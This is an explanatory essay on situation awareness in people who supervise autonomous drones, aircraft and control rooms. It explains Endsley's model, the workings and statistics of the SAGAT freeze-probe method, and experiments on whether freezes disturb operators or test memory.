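# Situation awareness under stress in operators of autonomous systems, and the limits of SAGAT in measuring it

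## What supervising an autonomous system demands, and what situation awareness means

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means for the task at hand, and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from aviation and is now used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition most researchers use, traced the concern back to the aircrews of the First World War in her chapter of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994). She listed air traffic controllers, power-plant operators, fire commanders and ordinary drivers among those who depend on it. People who oversee drones, driverless vehicles and remotely run ships have since joined them. These newer operators spend much of their time watching machines that need no help, and then must understand a fault within seconds,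 often under pressure. Of the several ways to test whether they do, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the most evidence behind it. In SAGAT, an experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the displays and questions the operator about the situation.

### One operator and ten drones

Suppose one woman supervises ten drones as they photograph the outside of an office tower. Each drone follows a planned route by itself, and she watches a map, a status board and occasionally a camera picture. One drone, eight metres from the glass, loses the satellite signal it uses to determine its position. This model has no other way of staying in place. A light wind starts to push it toward the building at half a metre per second, so she has sixteen seconds before it hits the glass.

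She must first perceive the relevant facts: which drone triggered the alert, how high it is, how close it is to the wall, which way the wind is blowing, and where the other nine drones are. Then she must understand what these facts mean. Without a position signal, the autopilot can't hold the drone in place or bring it home, and the icon on her map shows the drone's last known position, not its current one. Finally, she must predict what will happen next. The drone will hit the glass above a busy pavement unless she acts, but if she uses its camera to steer it away, she will stop watching the others, one of which has two minutes of battery left.

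Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the "elements in the environment within a volume of time and space" (Level 1), comprehending what they mean (Level 2) and projecting their state in the near future (Level 3). Each level builds on the one before, and a person can reach one without reaching the next. A novice may read every number on a status board as accurately as an expert and still not understand what the numbers mean together. The relevant elements depend on the job. Endsley thought it unrealistic to expect one list of them to serve both a fighter pilot and the operator of an automated factory, so researchers have to work out the list for each kind of system.

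The operator's job in the example is supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy's workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines this as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The job also includes planning beforehand, diagnosing faults when they occur, and learning from them afterwards. Most of the time, the operator only needs to monitor.

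One person could plausibly supervise ten drones, though US law mostly forbids it for now. Current civil rules let one person fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver (*GURU*, 2026, a paper on automating high-stakes operations). A broader rule for flights beyond the operator's line of sight was still under federal review in early December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The best evidence on fleet size comes from *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), in which six professional pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset, with fleets of up to 15 drones. The pilots maintained their awareness with five to ten drones, but with more they stopped following the whole fleet and reacted to alerts as they came up. Six pilots using one interface cannot establish a general limit, which surely depends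 on how much attention each machine needs. In field studies by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised 100 assorted robots, but *GURU* also reports that the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

### Awareness, decision and outcome

A drone operator can understand her situation perfectly and still choose badly, for instance by trying to fly the drone home by camera when she had every reason to land it on an empty roof nearby. She can also miss an alert and still avoid a crash because the wind shifts and the signal comes back. A researcher who looked only at whether the drone hit a building would misjudge her awareness in both cases.

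Operators can also make a reasonable decision based on a false picture of the situation. A well-known example is the US warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 and killed everyone aboard. Endsley, drawing on Gary Klein's reading of the accident, attributed the error to the crew's situation awareness. Confusing identification signals and a lack of correct information about changes in the aircraft's altitude led them to take it for an attacker. In the situation they believed they were in, the accepted response was to warn the aircraft off, then fire if it did not turn away.

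Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how pilots work with cockpit automation, saw a pilot perform correctly without full situation awareness in a flight simulator. Their chapter for Gilson and colleagues describes an aborted takeoff in which 65 per cent of the pilots did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust. Four of the twenty pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, but one of them explained afterwards that he had simply followed the standard procedure, without understanding what the automation was doing.

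Endsley's own data also show a loose connection between awareness and performance. In an experiment she reported in 1990, awareness was related to performance only among participants who had the skill to use it. Participants with poor awareness did not necessarily perform badly if they realised how little they knew and acted cautiously. She concluded that good awareness raises the odds of good performance without guaranteeing it. The main reason to measure awareness separately is that counts of crashes and near misses do not track it closely.

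### Endsley's account of how people build awareness

Endsley set out her model in full in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness, and holds that skilled people use mental models and goals to get around them.

The first demand is on attention. The senses register simple properties such as colour and movement across the whole scene at once, but only the most conspicuous items receive focused attention, which is limited. People facing many sources of information therefore sample them in turn. If the drone supervisor gives each drone two seconds, she returns to each one every twenty seconds, and her picture of it is out of date by however much it has changed since her last look. The error is trivial for a drone on its planned route, but one drifting at half a metre per second moves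 ten metres between looks, more than the eight metres she has. She depends on the alert to interrupt her round, and on having enough attention free to notice it.

What she perceives then enters working memory, where people briefly hold and combine a small amount of information. Projection puts an especially heavy load on it. The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens pointed out that a person who predicts has to keep in mind the present state, the future state, the rules that lead from one to the other, and the actions that would suit the future state. This is hard to do for even one of her ten drones.

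Experts manage because they rely heavily on long-term memory. With practice, people build mental models, which are stored knowledge of how a kind of system behaves. Endsley borrowed a formal description of these models from the psychologist John Holland and his colleagues. A person learns a function P that sorts things in the world into the model's categories, and a second function T′ that predicts the model's next state from its present one. If M is the way the real world changes, the model is good to the extent that T′(P(x)) matches P(M(x)) for a situation x, meaning that the model predicts what the person would see by waiting and looking. When the two disagree, the person refines the categories or the rules for predicting the next state. The model also supplies default values for whatever the person has not checked.

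Endsley calls the current state of such a model the situation model, and she treats the term as equivalent to situation awareness. An experienced supervisor who sees a signal lost close to a tall building recognises a familiar type of event. From the model, the supervisor understands what the event means and what will happen next, and often has a ready-made response, all with little load on working memory. A beginner has to reason all of this out in sixteen seconds.

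This shortcut can fail. If the supervisor takes the drone's first sideways movement for an ordinary correction against a gust, she may read each later sign as more of the same. Endsley calls this a representational error, and it is hard to escape because the supervisor uses the wrong model to interpret the evidence that should correct it. Defaults can mislead in a similar way. A supervisor who assumes that map icons are always current will be completely confident in the wrong position when the drone's icon is out of date, and Endsley counts people's confidence in their own picture as part of their awareness.

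Goals guide the whole process. While the supervisor is aiming for complete photographic coverage, she looks for gaps in the images and pays less attention to the drones' distances from the wall. According to Endsley, goals determine what a person looks for, but a striking pattern in the world can also make the person switch goals. Losing a drone's position should make the supervisor switch. Operators who cannot keep several goals in mind, or who are deep in a routine, may see the cue without recalling the goal it relates to.

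In Endsley's model, workload, stress and automation are outside influences on these steps. Workload uses up attention and working memory that awareness needs. Stress mainly affects the same two resources, mostly by narrowing what people attend to. Automation changes what the operator has to do with the information. Endsley expected that people who no longer work actively with the information would be less likely to maintain their awareness, which is now called the out-of-the-loop problem. She thought more automation might well increase the need for awareness, since someone still has to oversee the system and take over when it fails.

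### Workload is one thing and stress another

Researchers often raise workload and stress together in experiments, and the two are easily confused. Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. Acute stress is a short-lived physical and mental response to a threat, or to demands that seem to exceed a person's ability to cope.

Workload and stress can occur separately. A supervisor who replans the routes of all ten drones in a training exercise may have no spare capacity yet feel calm, because nothing depends on the result and she knows she can do it. If she is instead supervising a single drone that is coming down slowly over a crowd, and has already sent the only command that could help, she has almost nothing left to do, but she is under stress and her heart pounds.

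Workload and stress overlap. Endsley lists mental load among the psychological stressors, along with fear, uncertainty, time pressure and concern for one's reputation, and says that high workload is often the most important stressor in many dynamic systems. But she follows the psychologist George Mandler in holding that a stressor has its effect only if the person perceives it as dangerous or threatening. The same workload can therefore stress one operator and not another. Adding drones to an experiment makes the task more demanding, but it increases stress only if the participants feel threatened by the added demands.

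### Rival views of what there is to measure

Under Endsley's definition, a measure of situation awareness has to capture how closely the operator's picture of the situation, at all three levels, matches the facts at a given moment. SAGAT's design follows from this requirement. Other researchers have disputed the definition, and each alternative would call for a different kind of test.

Sarter and Woods think the search for the right definition is a waste of effort. They call situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", among them controlling attention, simulating events in the mind and keeping track of several developing problems at once. They also doubt that anyone can list the most important things to be aware of, because the meaning of any piece of data depends on its context. When questioned afterwards, 15 per cent of the pilots in their study who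 had not realised that the automatic throttle was in charge could describe the settings correctly. These pilots had the knowledge but did not use it when they needed it. Sarter and Woods therefore object that questions, including those in SAGAT, can bring out something the operator would never have thought of alone. In an earlier paper, *Situation awareness* (Woods and Sarter, 1991), they had already called for complex staged situations that unfold over time and for less intrusive ways of probing pilots in flight. In their view, a measure would have to capture whether the operator calls up the right knowledge, unprompted, as the incident develops.

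This position has a drawback for designers, who would like a single answer to whether a new display leaves operators better informed than the old one. A set of separate processes gives them several answers. Endsley's concept has probably lasted in part because designers can score it.

Kip Smith and Peter Hancock, also writing for Gilson and colleagues, define awareness as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness". They adopt a cycle described by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, in which the environment informs a person's knowledge, the knowledge directs action, and the action changes or samples the environment and so brings in new information. They see awareness as what keeps this cycle going competently, not as a snapshot of a mental model. Their evidence is that air traffic controllers who "lose the picture" of their airspace notice that they are losing it. Something in those controllers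 is judging the picture, so awareness must include more than the picture. Smith and Hancock also insist that goals and standards come from outside the person. If operators set their own goals, they argue, awareness would always be perfect, because whatever someone happened to notice would count as the goal. In the drone example, a supervisor absorbed in image quality would then count as fully aware even while the drone was heading for a collision. On this view, a measure of awareness would have to capture how well the operator's actions and continuing search for information meet the task's standards.

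Endsley partly answers the criticism that SAGAT captures only snapshots. She says that people build awareness over time and that it includes the past and the expected future as well as the present, so asking where a drone will be in ten seconds does test whether the operator understands its movement. It does not test how the operator reached that understanding, or whether they would have sought it without being asked.

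The most radical alternative locates awareness beyond the individual mind. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* sorts views of where awareness resides by discipline. Psychologists place it in people's minds, and treat a team's awareness as the sum of its members'. Engineers place it in the world, in the objects and displays that people use. Systems ergonomists place it in the interaction between the two, a view known as distributed situation awareness. On this view, the drones, the map, the alert and the supervisor hold different parts of the awareness the operation needs, and nobody has to hold all of it.

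This describes ordinary operation well, since the supervisor has no reason to remember ten sets of coordinates while the map shows them. Endsley's account of teams is stricter. Every member must have the awareness that their own duties require, so if two people need a fact, both must know it. The lost signal shows why the difference matters in an emergency. The equipment had tracked the drone's position for the supervisor, and when the receiver failed, no part of the system had that information any longer. She can recover it only from the camera picture and her memory of the building. A measure of distributed awareness would have to capture which person or device has each piece of information, and whether it reaches whoever needs it in time.

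## How SAGAT works, from the list of questions to the score

Endsley built SAGAT for fighter cockpits. In the 1980s the aircraft industry was offering many remedies for poor awareness, from better sensors to more automation, and designers needed to know which worked. Her conference paper *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (1988) presented the method as an objective measure of a pilot's awareness with a given aircraft design. Endsley wanted it to lead to cockpits that help pilots survive combat, and she tested it at the aircraft maker Northrop, where former military pilots fought simulated air battles. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes an early comparison of an old and a new avionics system, in which pilots were better at finding enemy aircraft with the new system's targeting upgrades.

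Other researchers were freezing simulators at about the same time. Endsley's chapter on measurement in Gilson and colleagues describes one team that stopped pilots to ask about navigation, threats and terrain, and another that asked for the location and identity of particular aircraft. Both covered only a few topics, while Endsley wanted to cover everything the operator needs to know, which is why the name includes the word "global". She had found that a three-dimensional display improved pilots' awareness of other aircraft's altitude but made them worse at judging range and direction, so a researcher who asked only about altitude would have recommended it.

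She chose to freeze the task because the alternatives looked worse. People who fill in a questionnaire after a trial remember events as neater than they were and forget early misunderstandings once they learn what was really happening, so their answers reliably reflect only the last moments of the trial. Questions during the task add work when the operator may have no capacity to spare, and can draw attention to information the operator had overlooked. During a freeze, the operator's memory is fresh and there is no other work to do.

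### From goals to queries

Researchers first need a list of what the operator has to know. They usually get it from a goal-directed task analysis, which Green and colleagues describe as a series of structured interviews with experts in the job. The analysts arrange the operator's goals in a hierarchy and identify the decisions each goal involves. For each decision, they list the information the operator needs (Level 1), how the operator has to combine it (Level 2) and what the operator has to predict (Level 3). The analysis takes a great deal of time, though for some jobs other researchers have already done it.

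For the supervisor of ten drones around an office tower, part of the result might look like this.

| Goal | Level 1 query | Level 2 query | Level 3 query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every drone clear of the building | How far is drone 4 from the wall? | Which drones are too close to the wall for this wind? | Which drones will hit the wall within a minute if nobody acts? |
| Bring every drone home with power to spare | What is the battery level of drone 7? | Which drones lack the charge to finish their routes? | Which drone will have to turn back first? |
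| Know where each drone is | Which drones have a satellite signal? | Which map icons show an out-of-date position? | Where will drone 4 be in ten seconds? |
| Photograph the whole tower | Which side is drone 2 photographing? | Which sides have gaps in their coverage? | Which side will still be unfinished in ten minutes? |

*Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control* (Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2000), a US Federal Aviation Administration study of a new radar display, includes a complete list of 16 queries. They range from the altitude and speed of an aircraft to which pairs of aircraft will come too close if they stay on their present courses. Controllers first marked every aircraft they could remember on an empty map of their airspace. The computer then highlighted some of those aircraft and prompted for each one's callsign, altitude, heading and so on. This order keeps the queries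 from revealing aircraft that the controller has forgotten. The altitude scores therefore cover only remembered aircraft and need to be read together with the location scores.

Endsley also tried to match the form of the answer to the way pilots think about the information. For altitude, her fighter pilots answered on a vertical scale from the ground to 70,000 feet instead of typing a number.

Every query needs a correct answer that the researchers can obtain. One of the Northrop experiments had 26 queries, but the simulator did not supply the data to check eleven of them and another five needed a subjective judgement, which left only ten for the analysis. Designers of a drone study would do well to check the simulator's logs before they settle the wording of the queries.

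### Practice, the freeze and the guess

In her chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Endsley recommends explaining each query beforehand and then running practice trials with frequent freezes. Three to five freezes are usually enough for people to become comfortable and clear up doubts about how to answer. Without them, the first scores would partly measure confusion about the questionnaire. The Northrop pilots had much more practice, with three instruction sessions and 18 practice trials.

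Operators should do their job as they normally would and treat the queries as secondary. Once the displays go blank, the operator answers from memory, usually on a separate computer. Notes and other visual aids have to be out of sight, and operators may not talk to each other. If several people share a simulation, the experimenter stops and restarts it for all of them at the same time.

Endsley tells experimenters to encourage guessing and not to penalise it. Experienced people act on default values in real work, so a supervisor's hunch that drone 7 must be at about half charge by now is part of her awareness. An operator who doesn't want to guess may skip the query.

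There is rarely time for the whole list at one stop, so the computer picks queries at random from the same full list each time. This keeps scores comparable across trials, people and displays. Random selection also stops operators from shifting their attention to the topics they expect to come up. If every query were about batteries, the supervisor would watch the batteries more closely and score higher, but would be less aware of something the experimenter was not measuring.

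Some queries will seem irrelevant to an operator at the moment of the freeze, but Endsley wants those answered too. The operator may think a query unimportant only because they have missed the fact that makes it important. Asking only about the most urgent matters would also hint at where to look. A supervisor who had just answered three questions about drone 4 would look at drone 4 as soon as the displays came back.

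An experimenter who is especially interested in one query can include it at every freeze, as long as they also ask a random selection from the full list. Suppose the drone list has 24 queries and operators answer 12 at each freeze. A randomly chosen query would come up at about half the freezes, so 36 freezes would produce only about 18 answers to it, compared with 36 for a query included every time.

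### When to freeze, and for how long

Endsley wants the timing of each freeze to be random. Earlier work had shown her that participants notice when freezes coincide with particular events or come at the same time in every trial. They can then prepare, and the freeze itself starts to improve their awareness. In a drone study that always froze just after a signal loss, supervisors would soon learn to memorise the screen whenever a signal dropped out. Random timing also gives a fair sample of busy and quiet periods, which researchers can separate in the analysis. However, a random freeze will rarely land on a short emergency.

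She adds two limits, which she calls an "informal rule". Freezes should not occur in the first three to five minutes, because operators need that time to build up a picture of the situation. They should also be at least one minute apart. She gives no separate reason for the one-minute gap, but operators presumably need time to resume the task, and two freezes close together would sample almost the same picture twice. Neither limit comes from an experiment that compared different values.

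For example, a trial might have 20 minutes of simulated flying and three freezes, all after the first five minutes. The computer can draw three random times from the remaining 15 minutes and start again if any two are less than a minute apart, which will happen in about a third of draws. One operator might get freezes at 6:40, 11:15 and 17:50, and another at 5:30, 7:05 and 9:20. The second operator has no freeze in the last ten minutes. Anyone who knows that there are always three can relax after the third, so it is wise to vary the number or keep it secret. Excluding such uneven draws would let other operators predict freezes too.

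Endsley knew of no limit on the number of freezes in a trial. She reported three in 15 minutes without ill effect, and researchers at the Halden reactor project in Norway froze one long nuclear power plant scenario 13 times.

She reports that a trial can be stopped for up to two minutes and then resumed without undue difficulty. She recommends restarting after a set time, however many queries the operator has answered, so that the interruption is the same for fast and slow responders. Memory seems to allow longer stops, since operators in an experiment that did not resume the trial could still report what they knew after five or six minutes. Controllers in the air traffic study took about five minutes to complete all the queries, then had a few seconds to look at the radar before traffic started moving again.

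### Scoring one answer

At each freeze, the simulator records the true state of everything the queries cover. Endsley recommends scoring an answer as correct if it falls within an acceptable band around the true value, and as incorrect otherwise. Her example is a pilot whose answer for ground speed is off by ten miles per hour. If drone 7's battery is at 34 per cent and the band is ten percentage points either side, any answer from 24 to 44 is correct, so a supervisor who answers 40 scores a point and a colleague who answers 50 does not.

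The tolerance band should reflect how large an error matters to the job. If a full charge lasts 30 minutes, ten points of battery equal three minutes of flying, which may or may not matter to a supervisor planning the trip home. A wider band also makes lucky guesses more likely. If battery levels were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an operator answered with random numbers, about 19 per cent of the answers would fall within ten points of the true level, and 36 per cent within twenty. Researchers therefore have to fix the band before they see the data, and scores on queries with different bands are not comparable.

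SAGAT scores answers against the state of the simulated world, which can differ from what the display showed. A supervisor who correctly reads and remembers an out-of-date map icon will give the wrong location and be scored as unaware. The score is useful to a designer comparing displays, but it would be an unfair measure of the supervisor's ability.

Logs often don't contain the correct answers to Level 2 and 3 queries. For these, Endsley accepts the judgement of an experienced observer who has access to all the information. In the air traffic study, an expert controller filled in an answer form from the radar data and flight records while the participant was answering. For a question such as where drone 4 will be in ten seconds, researchers could also copy the simulation at the freeze and run the copy forward without operator input.

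A query that the operator saw but left blank counts as incorrect, while one that the computer did not present at that stop does not count toward the score.

When a query is about whether something has changed, percentage correct mixes how well operators detect changes with how readily they report them. A supervisor who reports that every battery is low will catch every drone whose battery really is low. The Halden researchers Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø addressed this in SACRI, a version of SAGAT for nuclear control rooms, which they describe in Garland and Endsley. Operators report whether a quantity, such as the water level in a pressure vessel, has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each answer is a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection, and the totals give one figure for how well the operator tells real changes from none and another for the tendency to report change.

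### Comparing two displays

Suppose 12 supervisors each fly one 20-minute trial with the old status board and one with a new one, and half of them start with the old board. If each trial has three freezes and the battery query appears at every freeze, the researchers collect 36 answers to that query for each display. Endsley says 30 to 60 answers per query and design have been adequate when the same people use every design. If the researchers also want to measure performance, she suggests running half of all trials without freezes as a precaution, which would double the number of trials from 24 to 48.

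Suppose the supervisors are correct 27 times out of 36 with the new board (75 per cent) and 18 times out of 36 with the old one (50 per cent). A chi-square test compares these counts with what one would expect if the boards were equally good. There are 45 correct answers in all, so each board should have 22.5 correct and 13.5 incorrect. Every count differs from its expected value by 4.5, and the statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by its expected value:

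χ² = 4.5²/22.5 + 4.5²/22.5 + 4.5²/13.5 + 4.5²/13.5 = 4.8

The statistic exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The result is not robust, though, because a common correction for small tables lowers the statistic to 3.79, just below the threshold.

Studies with several displays, trials or groups usually rely on analysis of variance, which compares averages and requires the scores in each condition to have a similar spread. Proportions do not. The variance of a proportion p from n answers is p(1 − p)/n, so scores near 50 per cent vary much more than scores near 95 per cent. Endsley's remedy is the arcsine transformation. Her chapter writes it simply as the arcsine of the score, but the usual form takes the square root first:

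φ = arcsin(√p)

The slope of this curve is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). The variance of φ is approximately the slope squared times the variance of p, so the p(1 − p) terms cancel and leave 1/(4n) for any p. In the example, 75 per cent becomes 60 degrees and 50 per cent becomes 45 degrees, a difference of 15 degrees or 0.262 radians. With 36 answers for each board, the standard error of the difference is √(2/144), or 0.118. The difference is 2.2 standard errors, which agrees closely with the chi-square result.

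The same formula can be used to check Endsley's range of 30 to 60 answers, which she offers as a record of what had worked. If the true rates were 75 and 50 per cent, an experiment with 36 answers per display would find a significant difference only about three times in five. To have a four-in-five chance of finding one, the new board would have to raise the score from 50 to about 81 per cent. With 60 answers, it would still have to raise the score to about 74 per cent. Samples of this size can detect large improvements, but finding no difference is only weak evidence against a moderate one.

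All these calculations treat the 36 answers as independent, but they are not, because 12 people gave three answers each. A supervisor who habitually checks batteries will tend to get all three right, so her second and third answers add less information than answers from two new people would. Giving each supervisor one score per board and comparing the 12 pairs of scores avoids this problem.

The conclusion can depend on how the improvement is spread across supervisors. Suppose nine of the 12 supervisors each get one more answer right with the new board and three stay the same. The totals are 27 with the new board and 18 with the other, and a paired t-test on the 12 differences gives 5.7, far above the 2.2 needed for significance. Suppose instead that three supervisors go from none right to all three, while the other nine get two right with both boards. The totals are again 27 and 18, but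 t is only 1.9, and the researchers cannot rule out that three unusual people produced the whole effect. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the totals alone.

Endsley and colleagues had 120 freezes with each display in the air traffic study, but they correctly applied the arcsine transformation and tested the difference across their ten controllers. The new display listed the altitude, heading or speed that each manoeuvring aircraft was aiming for. Controllers using it knew 18.8 per cent of the time whether aircraft were following the advice they had been given, against 6.1 per cent with the standard display, a significant difference.

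It was the only significant difference between the displays among 19 SAGAT measures. At the 5 per cent level, 19 tests will produce about one false positive on average even if the displays are equally good. The finding is more believable than that suggests, because the new display showed exactly the information needed to answer the query, but it should still be replicated. Combining all the queries into a single score would avoid the problem of many tests, but it could hide the effects of a display that improves awareness of one thing and harms awareness of another. Endsley and colleagues also found little evidence to support combining queries. The drone researchers would do better to name in advance the two or three queries that the new board should improve, and to treat differences on the others as hypotheses for another experiment.

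## Experiments on whether the freeze disturbs the operator or tests memory

Endsley's advice about freezes depends on the claims that stopping the simulation does not change how operators work, before or after the stop, and that operators still remember what they knew while they answer the queries. If stopping does change their work, SAGAT alters the awareness it is meant to measure. If they forget during the freeze, a low score may reflect poor memory rather than poor awareness. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley reported two experiments and concluded that SAGAT neither intrudes on normal behaviour nor suffers from the limits of human memory. Other researchers have found both interference and forgetting.

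### Endsley's experiments with fighter pilots

Both experiments put experienced fighter pilots into simulated combat. In one, Endsley varied the time between the freeze and the answer, and the pilots' errors barely grew over five or six minutes. The other tested memory indirectly. She reasoned that pilots who lost track of the battle during a freeze would fight worse afterwards, so she stopped 15-minute trials up to three times and compared kills and losses with those in uninterrupted trials. The number of stops made no measurable difference.

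Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, a review for the US Air Force, noted that the memory result fits poorly with laboratory research, in which people who cannot rehearse new information lose it within seconds. Endsley accepted that her measures might have been too insensitive to detect forgetting, but thought it more likely that the pilots' expertise had protected their memory. The experiment with repeated stops cannot settle this, because a pilot who had forgotten where the enemy was could check the radar again when the simulation resumed.

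Expecting a freeze might also do harm, because operators may study the displays to prepare for the questions and neglect their work. Endsley tested this in a further study, which she describes in her chapter of Garland and Endsley. Six former military fighter pilots, with an average of 2,803 flying hours, each flew a single simulated aircraft into enemy territory against four computer-controlled fighters. They had to shoot down as many as they could and survive.

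Each pilot flew 15 trials in random order, for 90 in all. In five, Endsley told the pilot that she would measure only performance. In the other ten, she said that she might stop the simulation for queries, and in half of those she did so once, at a random moment, for two minutes. Comparing trials with and without the warning isolates the effect of expecting a stop, while comparing the warned trials that did and did not stop isolates the effect of the stop itself.

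Endsley compared the three conditions using analysis of variance. The test statistic, F, is the variation between the condition averages divided by the variation between trials within the same condition. F is close to 1 on average when the conditions make no difference, and with 90 trials it has to exceed about 3.1 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The number of kills was almost identical in all three conditions (F(2, 87) = 0.15, p = 0.861). Pilots were shot down slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came, but losses did not differ significantly between conditions (F(2, 87) = 1.53, p = 0.223). The pilots said afterwards that the warning had been irrelevant to them. Endsley concluded that neither a stop nor the threat of one significantly affects performance, and that the pilots had not prepared for the queries even unconsciously.

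### Why six pilots cannot show that there was no effect

A p-value of 0.223 means that differences at least this large would appear in about 22 per cent of such experiments if the conditions made no difference. It is not the probability that the conditions made no difference. A small experiment often produces a high p-value even when there is a real effect, so it matters how small an effect this one could have detected.

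If pilots lost their aircraft in 30 per cent of undisturbed trials, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. With 30 trials in each condition, the standard error of the difference after the arcsine transformation is √(2/(4 × 30)), or 0.129. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.36, which corresponds to a rise in losses from 30 to about 65 per cent. A rise from 30 to 45 per cent under the threat of a stop would matter to designers, but the experiment would have missed it more than three times out of four.

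This calculation, like Endsley's analysis, treats the 90 trials as independent. The 87 in F(2, 87) is the number of trials minus the number of conditions, which ignores that each pilot contributed 15 trials. Differences in skill between pilots therefore count as random noise, which can hide an effect. Suppose that half the pilots average one kill above the group's mean and half average one below, and that each pilot's own kills vary from trial to trial with a variance of 1. The differences in skill add another 1 to the variance, which doubles the denominator of F and halves F, even if the threat reduces every pilot's kills by the same number. Comparing each pilot's trials only with that pilot's other trials would have avoided this.

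The other consequence is that the ninety trials provide a good deal of evidence about these six people but little about pilots in general. If one operator in four habitually prepared for queries, a random sample of six would include no such operator about 18 per cent of the time.

To show that a freeze is harmless, a researcher has to decide beforehand how much harm would be too small to matter, and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Endsley reported no such limit. Every pilot also flew all three kinds of trial in mixed order, so a habit of memorising likely answers could have carried over into the trials without a warning and made the conditions look alike. Kills and losses are also an insensitive measure of attention, because a pilot could watch altitudes more closely in response to the queries, neglect something else and still shoot down the same number of aircraft.

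*Situation awareness of marine control room operators* (Whitcher, 2013) adapted SAGAT for ships' officers who control the loading and unloading of oil, chemicals and liquefied gas on tankers. In a high-fidelity simulator, the officers prepared for the questions, and Whitcher noted that this contradicted other researchers' claims. The officers monitor a process through instruments, so their work is more like a drone supervisor's than a fighter pilot's is.

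Fracker had expected this. A query about an item prompts the operator to attend to it in future, and implies a penalty for not doing so. He thought researchers could probably avoid the problem by ending the trial at the first freeze and never using that person again, but few could do so, since pilots are scarce and the experiments need a lot of data. Selecting queries at random reduces the incentive to watch any one item, but cannot remove a general incentive to memorise the screen.

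### Interruption and reorientation

McGowan and Banbury (2004) found that SAGAT-style interruptions made people worse at anticipating driving hazards. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2019), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, cite this result as evidence against Endsley's claim that freezes have only minor effects.

*Cognitive factors mediating situation awareness*, a thesis on the same kind of driving test, suggests how both findings could be right. The interruption from a freeze made drivers worse at anticipating hazards, but the query made them better at it by revealing what the task was about, an effect the thesis calls reorientation. The two effects appeared to cancel out.

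The same thing could happen in the drone example. Suppose a freeze delays the supervisor by two seconds when she returns, because she has to find her place on the map again. One of the queries was about distance from the wall, which reminds her to check distances, so she notices the next drifting drone two seconds sooner. Her average response time is unchanged, but the freeze has changed both how she works and what she attends to. Endsley's comparisons of trials with and without stops measure only the net effect, so they could not reveal that two effects had cancelled out. There is also no reason to expect the effects to cancel in other jobs. An expert who already knows what matters has little to gain from a hint, and may also lose less from the interruption.

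A freeze undermines a comparison between two displays only if it affects performance more with one than with the other, for example because one makes it much easier to resume the task. Researchers can check for this by analysing the first freeze of each trial separately, since no interruption has yet occurred in that trial, although the operator may already be expecting one.

### Fourteen seconds or six minutes

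De Winter and colleagues also cite Gugerty (1998), who found that people forgot information about a moving scene during the 14 seconds they needed to report all of it. Gugerty used a partial-report task, in which participants recall only some of the scene. If people remember a part better when they report it alone than when they report everything, they must have forgotten some of it while reporting the rest. In a 1997 driving study, he had asked participants to mark the positions of other cars on an overhead view of the road, which is very close to a SAGAT query.

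Endsley attributed her pilots' good memory to the tactical information being meaningful to them, whereas classic laboratory experiments use meaningless material such as random letters and digits. She supposed that the pilots drew on long-term memory to answer the queries and resume the mission. De Winter and colleagues' results give this some support, as their students could barely report the state of six abstract dials just after the screen went blank.

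But meaning alone can't explain why Gugerty's participants forgot so quickly, because traffic is meaningful too and driving is an everyday skill. The kind of information may matter more. The exact position of a moving object goes out of date quickly and is hard to work out from anything else, whereas the identity of an aircraft is stable and fits into a story. Fracker tested both kinds in non-pilots. He froze a combat-like task, removed one aircraft from the screen, and asked either where it had been or whether it was friendly, enemy or neutral. When the same people repeated the experiment the next day, the correlation between the two days was only 0.13 for the size of their position errors, compared with 0.49 for their accuracy about identity. Fracker suspected that he had measured positions more finely than people represent them. With a position measure this unreliable, real forgetting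 could easily go unnoticed.

The two results may also come from different stretches of the same curve. Suppose operators know 90 per cent of the answers at the moment of the freeze, and that their accuracy then falls quickly toward the 40 per cent they can work out from experience:

accuracy after t seconds = 40 + 50e^(−t/5)

Suppose operators' accuracy is 43 per cent after 14 seconds, and 40 per cent after both one minute and six minutes. A researcher comparing the one-minute and six-minute answers would find no forgetting, although the operators had lost more than half of what they knew before the first minute was over. Stable accuracy over several minutes is therefore compatible with a steep drop in the first few seconds. To separate the early drop from the later plateau, researchers would have to ask the queries in random order, record the second at which each answer arrives, and test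 both experts and beginners. Neither Endsley nor Gugerty set out to test recall under acute stress, which may affect memory in its own way.

Expertise probably does help, but Fracker pointed out that a pilot who answers from long-term memory may not have been aware of the fact when the simulation froze. The question may have prompted the pilot to work it out. Fracker distinguished momentary awareness, which is what a person knows at a given moment, from reflective awareness, which is what they can reconstruct with time to think. He feared that a freeze measures reflective awareness when researchers want to measure momentary awareness. Endsley encourages guessing, which is reasonable for a supervisor who already assumes that drone 7 is at half charge and acts accordingly. It is much less reasonable for one who takes 30 seconds of a freeze to deduce that drone 4 must be close to the wall, if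 in the real emergency she would have had 16 seconds to deduce it and act.

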